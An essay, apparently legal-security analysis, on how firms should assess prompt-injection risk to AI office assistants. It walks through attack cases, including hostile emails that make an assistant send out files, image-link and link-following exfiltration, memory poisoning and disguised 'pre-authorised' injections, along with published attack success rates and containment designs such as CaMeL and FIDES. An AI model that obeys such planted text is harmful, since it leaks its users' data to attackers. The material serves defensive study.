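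Meta's main example is an email assistant much like the firm's. It can have B and C if it reads mail only from trusted senders. It can have A and C if it works in a test environment with no sensitive data. It can have A and B if it sends mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

An agent can also change configuration partway through a task. It might browse the web without access to internal systems, then gain that access once the software has cut off its communication with the outside. The switch has to be one-way, because any hostile text from the web will still be in the model's input alongside the internal files.

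Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule as the best practical advice available and credited it with filling the gap in his own test. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", although an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without any private data. He noted that making an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

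An agent that reads public reviews and posts replies from a company's account holds nothing confidential, but an attacker could use it to publish a libel about a competitor. One of the rule's authors replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter for security. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but it leaves the deployer to decide whether its social media account is a sensitive system. A deployer who takes B to mean only "private data" will wrongly conclude that it is not.

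The combination of A and B also has a weakness. A hijacked assistant that cannot send anything can still falsely tell its user that a supplier has new bank details, and the user may then pay the attacker. Meta says that the rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers, and that it supplements the older principle of giving each program only the access it needs.

### Dropping to the writer's privileges

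David C recommends a simpler rule, that while a model is processing someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger who emails the firm cannot search its files, so a model reading the stranger's email should not be able to either. He credits the rule to an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, and it is essentially the same as the fix for Hardy's compiler.

The rule also helps against insiders. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance describes an agent that installs security patches and has permission to write almost anywhere on the company's devices. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. If the agent had held only that person's privileges, it could not have deleted them.

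Permissions are hard to set when a text has several authors. Suppose a colleague forwards a supplier's email with a comment at the top. The colleague is allowed to search the firm's files and the supplier isn't, but the model reads both passages as one sequence. The safe choice is to limit the assistant to the privileges of the least privileged contributor. However, a single paragraph pasted from a supplier into a forty-page internal report would then stop the assistant from consulting any other file while it works on the report, and staff would soon ask for an exception.

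### The office assistant, line by line

The firm's assistant reads email, searches files and sends messages, so it has all three parts of the trifecta and all three of Meta's properties. Suppose it also keeps notes from one session to the next. The firm might record its review like this:

| Input, and who can write to it | Power | Worst outcome | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email: anyone | Search every file the employee can open | A stranger chooses which confidential files the assistant reads | Remove file search from the part that reads email |
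| Incoming email: anyone | Send messages to any address | Files leave the firm, or clients receive false invoices from a genuine address | Remove sending; the assistant writes drafts and the employee sends them |
| Incoming email: anyone | Show the employee a summary | An image link leaks other emails, or a false summary leads to a payment to a fraudster | Show plain text without images or links; staff confirm new bank details by phone |
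| Company files: staff, and outsiders whose documents staff have saved | Search files and answer questions | Hidden text in a saved document falsifies an answer or sends out other files | Keep in a separate part with no email or web access, limited to current projects |
| Saved notes: anyone whose text the assistant has read | Reuse notes in later sessions | Monday's hostile email controls Thursday's file search | Turn off |

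The firm now has two assistants. One summarises mail and writes drafts, and the other answers questions about files. To answer a supplier's question about an order, an employee asks the file assistant and copies its answer into the draft. This takes longer than before, and a firm that answers hundreds of such questions a day could lose a significant amount of time.

The mail assistant reads private data and untrusted content but cannot send anything out, so it passes Willison's test. It also has Meta's A and B. Saving a draft changes state slightly, but only the employee can send it. The privilege-drop rule is harder to satisfy, because a stranger who writes to the firm has no right to read the rest of the employee's inbox. The firm could comply by giving the model one email at a time in a fresh session, so that a hostile email cannot expose the others or alter their summaries.

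With that change, the attacker can do little more than make the assistant misdescribe the attacker's own email. Most of the remaining risk is old, since strangers could always lie to employees by email. It is somewhat worse now because an employee may trust the assistant's summary more than a stranger's message, so the phone call about bank details stays on the list.

### Connections that reviews miss

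An assistant is easiest to install if it acts as the employee who uses it. Employees tend to collect permissions from old projects and previous jobs. They rarely open files they don't need, but a hijacked assistant can search every file the employee can open in minutes. techUK (2026), a British trade association, warns that organisations cannot simply extend access controls designed for people to AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cite a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Turner reports that the NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity, separate from any user's, with only the permissions its task requires.

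Many outbound channels are easy to overlook because they do not look like ways to send data. An image in a message is often a web address from which the reader's software fetches the picture. A hijacked assistant can include an image address that points to the attacker's server and has stolen text added to the end. When the reader's software requests the picture, the server records the whole address, including the stolen text, without anyone clicking anything.

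In May 2026 Willison described such a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. The emails could contain external images, and opening such an email could give an attacker working download links for the user's files. A mail tool that refuses outside addresses would not have stopped this, because the email went only to the user.

Search and browsing tools can also leak data. Notion's agent had a search tool that accepted web addresses, so an attacker could have the agent "search" for an address containing a client list. Anthropic had been more careful with Claude's web-fetching tool, which could not open addresses that the model made up but could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul, a researcher, built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links one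 at a time. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links. A reviewer should therefore check, for every tool, whether an outsider could observe any choice the agent makes with it.

A review that considers one session at a time can miss hostile text stored in memory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* warns that an agent can save such text and act on it long after the original source has gone. Suppose the assistant reads a false supplier's email on Monday and saves a note that pricing files go to a certain address. On Thursday it handles only internal documents and appears to have only Meta's B and C, but the note came from the false supplier's email, so the session has A as well. If an agent has ever read outside material, deployers who keep its memory turned on should treat that memory as an input that anyone can write to.

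Someone may also add a tool after the review. Willison blames part of this problem on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, because it encourages users to combine tools from different sources. A combination can be dangerous even if each tool passed its own review. A single tool can also have the whole trifecta. GitHub's official connector could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish proposed changes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions. Versions matter because an update can give a tool a new power that nobody at the firm decided to allow. The deployer should go back to the two lists whenever the system gets a new tool, input or credential.

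### Declining to deploy

Sometimes the power that makes an agent useful also makes the worst outcome intolerable. An agent that reads invoices emailed by anyone and pays them is one example. Without the power to pay, it could only do data entry. Splitting it into one agent that reads and another that pays does not help much, because the amount and the account number still come from a stranger's text. The firm needs to check each payment independently against its own records, and if it cannot, it should keep the model away from payments.

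David C warns that some uses may not suit language models. The NCSC adds, in a post reprinted by New Business, that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. Lord Reid made a similar point in *Bolton v Stone* when he said that cricket should not be played on a ground if it cannot be played there without creating a substantial risk.

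Businesses have switched these systems off. In January 2024, the delivery company DPD turned off its AI customer-service bot after customers discovered they could make it swear, which is far less harmful than leaking a payroll file.

Refusing a design also has drawbacks, and the Frontier Model Forum rightly tells deployers to weigh security against usability. Staff who cannot have an approved assistant may connect their mailboxes to one that nobody has reviewed. A firm that rejects one design should usually look for a narrower one it can accept.

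### A record that an outsider can check

A judge, regulator or buyer who reviews the decision two years later will need to know what the firm knew and chose at the time. The firm should keep the two dated lists as the core of its record. The record should also include the worst outcome the firm identified, the limits it considered, the estimated cost of each, and its reasons for adopting or rejecting them. It should name the person who accepted the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all chosen precautions.

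Turner reports that the NCSC advises organisations to document which activities are inside and outside the agent's scope, and any "red lines" it must not cross. According to the post in New Business, before they connect the agent to real data they should settle who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

A risk entry might read "the assistant can open payroll files; summarising mail does not require this; access removed on 3 March". An outsider can check this against the system's settings if the firm saved a copy of them on launch day. Without that copy, the entry is evidence only that somebody intended to remove the access. A vaguer entry, such as "prompt injection: medium risk, mitigated by vendor safeguards", gives an outsider almost no information.

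The rejected limits are likely to matter most in a lawsuit, where the claimant can focus on the least burdensome one. If the firm recorded that having the system draft messages instead of sending them would take each employee half an hour a day, and explained why that was too much for the harm it would prevent, a court can assess the reasoning. If the firm recorded a limit that would have imposed little burden and gave no reason for rejecting it, the claimant can use that as evidence of carelessness.

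## How far filters and model training reduce the risk

Even when a firm restricts what its assistant may read and do, a hijacked assistant can give an employee a false summary, and an agent with wider powers can do worse. Firms usually make hijackings rarer through filtering and model hardening, and suppliers publish figures for how well these work. Those figures need careful reading because they can vary widely between tests. In September 2026, one company published attack success rates for a single model that ranged from zero to 57%.

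### Where each defence acts

A defence might stop the false supplier's email at several points. Before the model reads the email, the software can mark which text to trust, as Spotlighting does with special delimiters. Another method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the employee's request after the email to help keep the model on that task. Both add little overhead, but the model may still act on the email. Early developers added lines such as "browsing: disable" to their instructions, and attackers soon responded with "browsing: enable".

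The developer can also train the model on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the company's standing instructions first, then the user's request, then material from emails, web pages and tools. The model is shown examples in which lower-ranked text contradicts higher-ranked text, and is rewarded for following the higher-ranked text. This makes a command in an email less likely to produce a tool call, but it is still possible because the model has only learned a tendency to follow the ranking.

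An input classifier scores how closely each email resembles an attack, and the software blocks any email that scores above a threshold. If a firm receives 10,000 emails a week, five of them hostile, and its classifier catches 95% of hostile emails but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, it will block about 100 honest emails a week along with four or five attacks. Staff who check the blocked mail will mostly find emails from real customers, and may start releasing everything. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but lets more attacks through.

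Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes two further defences. Prompt injection probes inspect the result of each tool call, such as a web page or an opened file, before the model acts on it, so they cover hostile text that turns up halfway through a task. In "auto mode", the default in the company's coding agent, a second classifier checks what the model is about to do and blocks tool calls that look dangerous. In the office example, it would examine the command to send the pricing file to an unfamiliar address, a step the theft requires however the attacker disguises the email.

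An action classifier is a filter, so a deployer that lists it among its fixed limits misdescribes its own system. It resembles containment because it runs outside the main model and can stop a command that a hijacked model has produced, but it makes a statistical judgement about whether a message is dangerous in its context. The firm sometimes sends price files to real suppliers, so a plausible story in the email can make the theft look like ordinary business. A mail tool that refuses outside addresses compares the address with a list, so the story makes no difference.

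Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat the probes and the action classifier independently. If each missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, 1% would get past both. If well-written emails tended to fool both, the figure would be closer to 10%.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers used to test most defences against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed that such tests prove little. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences with methods chosen to suit each one. Ten of the defences dealt mainly with prompt injection, and the other two dealt with jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers.

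In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best to propose better ones. Some versions trained a language model to write the attacks, and others generated variations of successful texts. The team also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most defences had found success rates near zero. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but an adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four input classifiers failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71%.

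One attack that got past a classifier was a note saying that company policy required staff to log each rescheduled meeting by deleting a temporary tracking file. The note reads like an ordinary office instruction, so a classifier strict enough to block it would also block many real ones.

A cleverer defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If both runs produce the same tool call, the tool results must have caused it. The search found attacks that beat MELON 76% of the time without using any information about how it works. When the search used that information, the attacks also told any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the injected instructions. The second run then didn't produce the matching tool call, and the success rate rose to 95%.

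This work refuted the near-zero figures, but a firm cannot infer from it how often a criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers a great deal of computing power and let the search use the classifiers' confidence scores. They tested whether each defence could be broken and set aside how hard that was, though the difficulty would matter a good deal to a court estimating the likelihood of harm. They also accept that classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

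Their findings are less discouraging about training that generates new attacks as it runs. In image recognition, this method gave meaningful protection, though only against the kinds of attack used, while training against a fixed set of attacks failed quickly. OpenAI's joint training of GPT-Red and its defending models is closer to generating new attacks than to using a fixed set. How much it protects a model depends on how inventive GPT-Red's attacks are compared with those people will use against the finished product.

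### What a success rate counts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, and sponsored by several large developers and the UK AI Security Institute. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the model take the harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final answer.

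Every model failed at least some of the time. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. But they found at least one way into Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%, and into Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The rate per attempt indicates how much persistence an attack takes. When attackers can keep trying, a deployer most needs the rate per scenario, because it indicates how many of the agent's jobs a persistent crowd can subvert. A supplier that quotes only the 0.5% leaves this rate out.

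The success rate depends on which attempts are counted. Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, usually after seeing how the model responded. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the attempts but 12.8% of the submissions. The larger total includes abandoned experiments, many of them by beginners. A few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, and a firm targeted by one of them faces a higher success rate than the average.

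Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which tool call they needed to cause. Criminals rarely know that much. But the bound applies only to attackers like these participants, working for three weeks, and a good team could produce a better-equipped attacker with a month's work.

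### One model, five tests

In its September 2026 card, Anthropic reports several tests of Claude Fable 5.1. Gray Swan's benchmark uses 1,804 attacks from its public contests, chosen because they worked on several models. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, improves through search, training and human advice. It made 200 attempts at each scenario. The browser test used auto mode as the injection safeguard, while the computer-use and coding tests used only the probes.

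| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacks | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | Fixed | 0.1% in one attempt; 1.0% within 15 | Not tested |
| Browser use, 110 scenarios | Fixed | 2.64% of attempts; 10 scenarios | No successes |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Shade | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Earlier Shade | 9.26% of attempts; 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts; 18 scenarios |
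| Coding, same 40 scenarios | Stronger Shade | 56.87% of attempts; 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts; 36 scenarios |

The 0.1% and zero figures are both accurate. The browser result is good, but red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) developed those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody tuned them to get past auto mode. The test therefore shows only that auto mode stops attacks designed for a different target.

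The two coding results show how much an attack's success rate depends on the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Claude Opus 5 without probes, the success rate rose from 2.68% of attempts to 90.93%, with the same 40 scenarios and the same number of attempts. A deployer that relied on the 2.68% rate would have underestimated the risk from a stronger attacker.

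Anthropic considers the stronger attacker highly permissive and useful mainly as a stress test. Gray Swan optimised it on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a criminal does not know how a firm has set up its agent and risks detection with every failed attempt. This is a fair reason not to treat 57% as a forecast. However, many firms run the same popular coding agent in much the same way, and an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it in private.

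The probes clearly help in coding. They stopped about four-fifths of the successful attempts by the stronger Shade against Opus 5, but less than a fifth of those against Claude Sonnet 5, which was harder to attack even without the probes. One likely reason is that an email or file subtle enough to succeed against a resistant model is also subtle enough to evade the probes. If so, a deployer cannot multiply the two failure rates as though they were independent.

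The table also doesn't show which model answered each request. When Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests block one sent to Fable 5.1, an older model can answer instead. In the stronger coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, including every one that led to a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. This doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the cybersecurity classifier probably diverted the requests that contained the most dangerous commands, and Fable 5.1 may have faced the easier ones.

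A deployer buys a product that includes both models. Its customers benefit little from the stronger model if most risky requests go to the weaker one, and here a precaution against one danger has increased exposure to another. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, the substitution made no visible difference, with one successful attack in 1,653 runs through the older model and four in 5,471 through Fable 5.1. A buyer should ask which models may answer requests and ask for test results from the product's normal settings.

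According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported on 7 October that its GPT-6 Sol model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The failure rate was therefore almost 300 times higher for indirect injections (2.87%) than for direct ones (0.01%). The indirect rate is the relevant one for the office assistant. Unless the tests used the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards, that rate does not show that the model is weaker than one with a 1.0% rate or stronger than one with a 9.26% rate.

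Such figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) eight days later. A more capable model is not always harder to hijack. Sonnet 5, a less capable model than Opus 5, let through 19.47% of the stronger Shade's attempts, against 90.93% for Opus 5 (both with extended reasoning turned on). In the public contest, the relationship between capability and resistance was too weak to distinguish from chance. A deployer whose supplier changes the model should therefore check the new rate rather than assume it has improved.

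### Repeated attempts and tests without failures

The 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts at 1% each also applies to 1,000 attempts at 0.1% each:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A model that is ten times harder to hijack lets the deployer withstand ten times as many attempts at the same overall risk. That is useful, but an attacker who automates email can easily send ten times as many messages. Rounding also affects the estimated risk. The benchmark's 0.1% comes from five successes in 7,124 runs, which is closer to 0.07%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 50%.

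The outcomes of real attempts are correlated. Suppose an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 firms that use the same assistant, and there is a 0.1% chance that it works on all of them and a 99.9% chance that it works on none. The average number of successes is still one, but when the attack works, all 1,000 firms lose their files. Most attacks fall between this case and independence. In the contest, one participant's template, which told the model it was in a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded against the more resistant model families, at least half worked again on the same model. So an attacker who has succeeded once has much more than a 0.1% chance of succeeding on the next attempt.

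Dependence between attempts can also help the deployer, because an email that fails once will probably fail again if the attacker resends it unchanged. The 63% figure is best read as an illustration of how a low success rate per attempt can add up to a large risk when attackers can easily try many times, not as a prediction for any particular firm.

A test with no failures calls for a different calculation. If the true failure rate is p and the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 110 scenarios is (1 − p)¹¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

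p = 1 − 0.05^(1/110) ≈ 2.7%.

A system that fails in 2.7% of scenarios would still pass all 110 about one time in 20, so the browser result for Fable 5.1 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7%. Dividing three by the number of scenarios gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

The attackers made ten attempts in each scenario, but these provide much less information than attempts in ten different scenarios, because an agent that fails once in a scenario tends to fail there again. In the tests without safeguards, the 29 successful attempts occurred in only ten scenarios. If successes had fallen at random among the 1,100 attempts, they would have occurred in about 26. A supplier would therefore be wrong to calculate the limit from all 1,100 attempts and claim 0.27%.

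The scenarios may also not be independent, because the same organisation selected them and the attacks all began as attempts on one older model. If the 110 scenarios were variations on 30 situations, the limit would rise to about 9.5%. More importantly, the calculation covers only further scenarios and attacks of the same kind. It places no limit on how often someone could succeed after studying auto mode for a month and writing a new attack.

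### Whether hardening is becoming good enough

Relying on better models can be defended. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Claude Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Employees also fall for fraudulent emails, and the law does not require a firm to employ only people who never do. Reasonable care allows some failures, and each improvement in the models reduces the probability of harm, which a court would weigh.

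A large enough improvement could change whether leaving out a precaution is negligent. In the earlier example, the firm with filters alone faced a 2% chance each year of losing $5 million, and a ban on outside email was worth its cost of $80,000 a year. If a better model cut the chance to 0.2%, the expected loss would be $10,000 a year. The ban could save at most that much, so a firm that left it out would not be negligent under Hand's formula.

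It is hard to convert a published rate into the chance of a loss in a year. Suppose the firm receives 20 independent hostile emails annually. If each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 2%. If the sender had a tool that succeeded against the firm's assistant 12.80% of the time, as the stronger Shade did in coding with the probes on, the chance would be about 94%. The firm cannot know which sender it will get, and neither test helps it find out.

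A firm knows something about what it has to lose. An attacker might spend a month on an email to redirect a $5 million payment, but will not do that to steal a list of birthdays. Probability and severity are separate terms in Hand's formula, but with a deliberate attacker the probability tends to rise with the potential gain. The low rates from fixed tests are therefore less trustworthy when more is at stake, which is when a firm would most like to rely on them.

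Nasr and colleagues argue that even a test that fails to break a defence does not prove it robust. This is the strongest reason not to give an agent dangerous powers on the basis of a low attack success rate. Dziemian and colleagues likewise call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering it, even though their contest found large differences between models. A well-hardened model with good filters may be all that reasonable care requires for an assistant whose worst outcome is a misleading summary. But if the assistant can send out any file in the company, a block rate of 99% or 99.9% does not establish how much a determined attacker could take.

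Those differences between models still matter to a deployer's duty. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against the best model from another company, while most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's models ran with its standard blocking classifiers and the others may have had different protections. But a firm would find it hard to defend choosing one of the most vulnerable models for an agent that reads strangers' email if a more resistant one would have done the job at a similar price. The same applies to turning off its supplier's probes to save a little time.

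## Designs that limit what a hijacked system can do

A more resistant model is hijacked less often, but the deployer still has to plan for an attack that succeeds. Containment designs put ordinary software between the model and its tools. When the model outputs a command, such as a request to send a file, the software checks it against a fixed policy and either runs it or refuses it. The check covers only the command, its arguments and, in more elaborate designs, where the arguments came from, so the persuasiveness of a hostile email has no effect on it.

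These designs draw on two ideas from the 1970s. Least privilege means giving each program only the access its job requires. A reference monitor checks every attempt to use a protected resource. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson required that the monitor be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for people to verify.

Bypasses can be hard to foresee. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a command-line assistant that was reading a spreadsheet of customers. Text in one cell made the model put other customers' details into its answer, in the form of a display code. The Mac's Terminal program interpreted the code and looked up an internet address containing the details, which sent them to the attacker. The model had called no tool, so a monitor that checked only tool calls would not have stopped the attack.

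### CaMeL on the office assistant

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the work between two models and a program that runs between them. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain its operation in detail. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise the unread mail and send the summary to a manager. The planning model receives this request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program:

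```
mail = read_unread_mail()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", mail)
send_email(to="manager@firm.example", body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the mail, including the false supplier's message with its hidden paragraph about the pricing file, and passes it to the quarantined model, which can read and write text but cannot call tools. The hidden paragraph may hijack that model completely and corrupt the summary. The attacker still cannot get the file, because no line of the program searches the company's files and the planning model finished writing the program before the interpreter opened the mail.

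A fixed plan gives less protection when it needs something from the email. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the price list to the supplier who requested it that morning:

```
mail = read_unread_mail()
address = quarantined_model("Find the supplier's address", mail)
prices = find_file("current price list")
send_email(to=address, attachment=prices)
```

Now the hidden paragraph only has to make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, without adding a step. To stop this, the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. The address came from an email that anyone could have written, and only staff may read the price list. Before running the last line, the interpreter applies the firm's policy for outgoing mail, which might require that every recipient be allowed to read the attachment. Under that policy, the interpreter would block the email because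 the attacker may not read the price list. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such agents, works through a similar case where an address extracted from an untrusted email stays untrusted wherever the program later uses it.

The interpreter would also block the list from going to a genuine supplier, because its records do not show which recipients are genuine suppliers. The firm could let the employee decide, or someone could maintain a list of suppliers entitled to see prices.

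On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues cite these figures, which come from CaMeL's designers. A firm that already tolerates a 16% failure rate might well accept 23%, but later tests on harder tasks have found much larger drops in task completion.

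### Six simpler patterns

Many agents can get some of this protection without an interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns that share the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

- Action selector: the model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the result. A customer-service bot might only be able to send links to the customer's last order or the password page.
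- Plan-then-execute: the model lists its tool calls before reading anything untrusted. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a call, but it can change the wording of an email that the plan sends.
- Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns something too limited to carry an instruction, such as yes or no. A hostile file in a search for invoices can then do little more than pass itself off as an invoice.
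- Dual LLM: a model with tools refers to untrusted text only by placeholder, while a model without tools reads it. Ordinary software fills in the placeholders when it runs a command. Willison proposed this in 2023.
- Code-then-execute: the model writes a program before any untrusted text arrives, as in CaMeL.
- Context minimisation: software removes text from the model's input once it has served its purpose. For example, it can turn a customer's request for a car quote into a database query and delete the request, along with any hidden demand for a discount, before the model writes the reply.

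Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each of their patterns prevents the agent from doing arbitrary tasks. The firm in the example already limits its assistant in a similar way by having it summarise one email per session, which is close to the map-reduce pattern.

### Splitting one agent into two

Dividing an agent's job between two parts with different permissions can stop many attacks. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, March 2026) reports a test that began with 22,899 hostile emails from a public competition. Against an ordinary agent running GPT-5 mini, 649 of them succeeded. Cheng and Tsao then split the work between a reader, which summarised the email but could not send anything, and an actor, which could send email but saw only the reader's summary. Two of the 649 attacks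 (0.31%) still worked. Making the reader put its summary into a form with fixed fields stopped those two as well. When they used the form without the split, 92 attacks succeeded.

These results probably overstate the design's protection a little. Cheng and Tsao chose the 649 attacks because each had worked once, but models vary from run to run, so some would probably have failed on a second try even without a defence. They also did not test attacks written to get through the reader to the actor. Such attacks would have a route, because 63.7% of the reader's summaries in the full design still contained injected material.

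Peters-Gill and colleagues show how such a route can work even when every agent runs CaMeL. They built a system in which one agent queried a database, one sent messages and one coordinated the other two. A user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but a record in the database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the entire request as coming from its user. The messaging agent then planned an extra email and sent the details to the outsider.

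The repair passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the record of where the data came from. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the repair. Few of the benchmark's standard attacks exploited the gap, but an attacker who knows about it can target it. A buyer whose supplier advertises that every agent is secure should therefore ask what the agents pass to each other.

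*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a split that needs less rebuilding. One agent reads untrusted text and, at each step, may pass a short hint to a second agent that holds the tools. The second agent can change course as the work proceeds, so the design suits jobs such as fixing software bugs. Hu and colleagues report that it keeps most of the original agent's usefulness while stopping injections in their tests. Its security depends on the hints being short, because they observed that attacks on the strongest current models tend to be long. That may not last, since an instruction to email a file to a given address fits on one line. They also filter each hint with a detector.

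### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a Microsoft design, is more flexible than CaMeL because its planning model can choose each step after seeing some of the results. It gives every piece of data two labels, one recording whether the data is trusted and the other listing who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

When the agent combines data, ordinary software combines the labels and keeps the stricter result. Anything derived from trusted and untrusted text counts as untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read a file, and Ben, Carl and Dee may read an email, then the readers of a summary of both are

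{Ann, Ben, Carl} ∩ {Ben, Carl, Dee} = {Ben, Carl}.

The software then applies two policies. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text contributed to it. It may send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. A deployer can require either policy or both for each tool.

FIDES hides untrusted results behind variable names, so the planning model can move an email without reading it. If the model opens the email, its whole context becomes untrusted and it loses access to the consequential tools. The planning model can instead have a quarantined model answer a restricted question, such as whether any of three emails asks for a meeting. An attacker can falsify the answer but cannot fit an instruction into a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details and the software passes them to the calendar, so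 a hostile email could still create a false meeting.

On AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent running GPT-4o. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policies off and none with them on. The benchmark's automatic scoring recorded three successes with the policies on, but Costa and colleagues rejected these after inspecting them. The result is partly due to the labelling, because they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the policies covered every field the attacks used. A firm labelling its own systems has no list of the fields attackers will use.

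FIDES completed far fewer tasks than the basic agent without policies. With GPT-4o and no attack under way, it completed 59% of office tasks, compared with 75% for the basic agent, and 52.5% of banking tasks, compared with 98.8%. Many of the banking failures were by design, because the tasks involved reading a file and doing what it said. FIDES did better with a better model, completing 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

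### Rules for each tool, and sandboxes

Progent checks each tool call against rules the deployer writes about tools and their arguments, such as allowing email only to the firm's own addresses or forbidding file deletion. It does not track where data came from. *Progent* (2025) describes a proxy that a deployer can place between an existing agent and its model, which takes much less work than rebuilding the agent around CaMeL.

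A model can also write the rules for each request and revise them as results arrive. This saves labour but makes it harder to call the limits fixed. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the model to loosen the rules, and that rules written by hand are prone to mistakes.

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues attacked that weak point with injections that described the harmful action as a routine, pre-authorised step, hoping that the rule-writing model would permit it. Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the disguised attacks succeeded against it 2.6% of the time. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack also fell from 45% to 27%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

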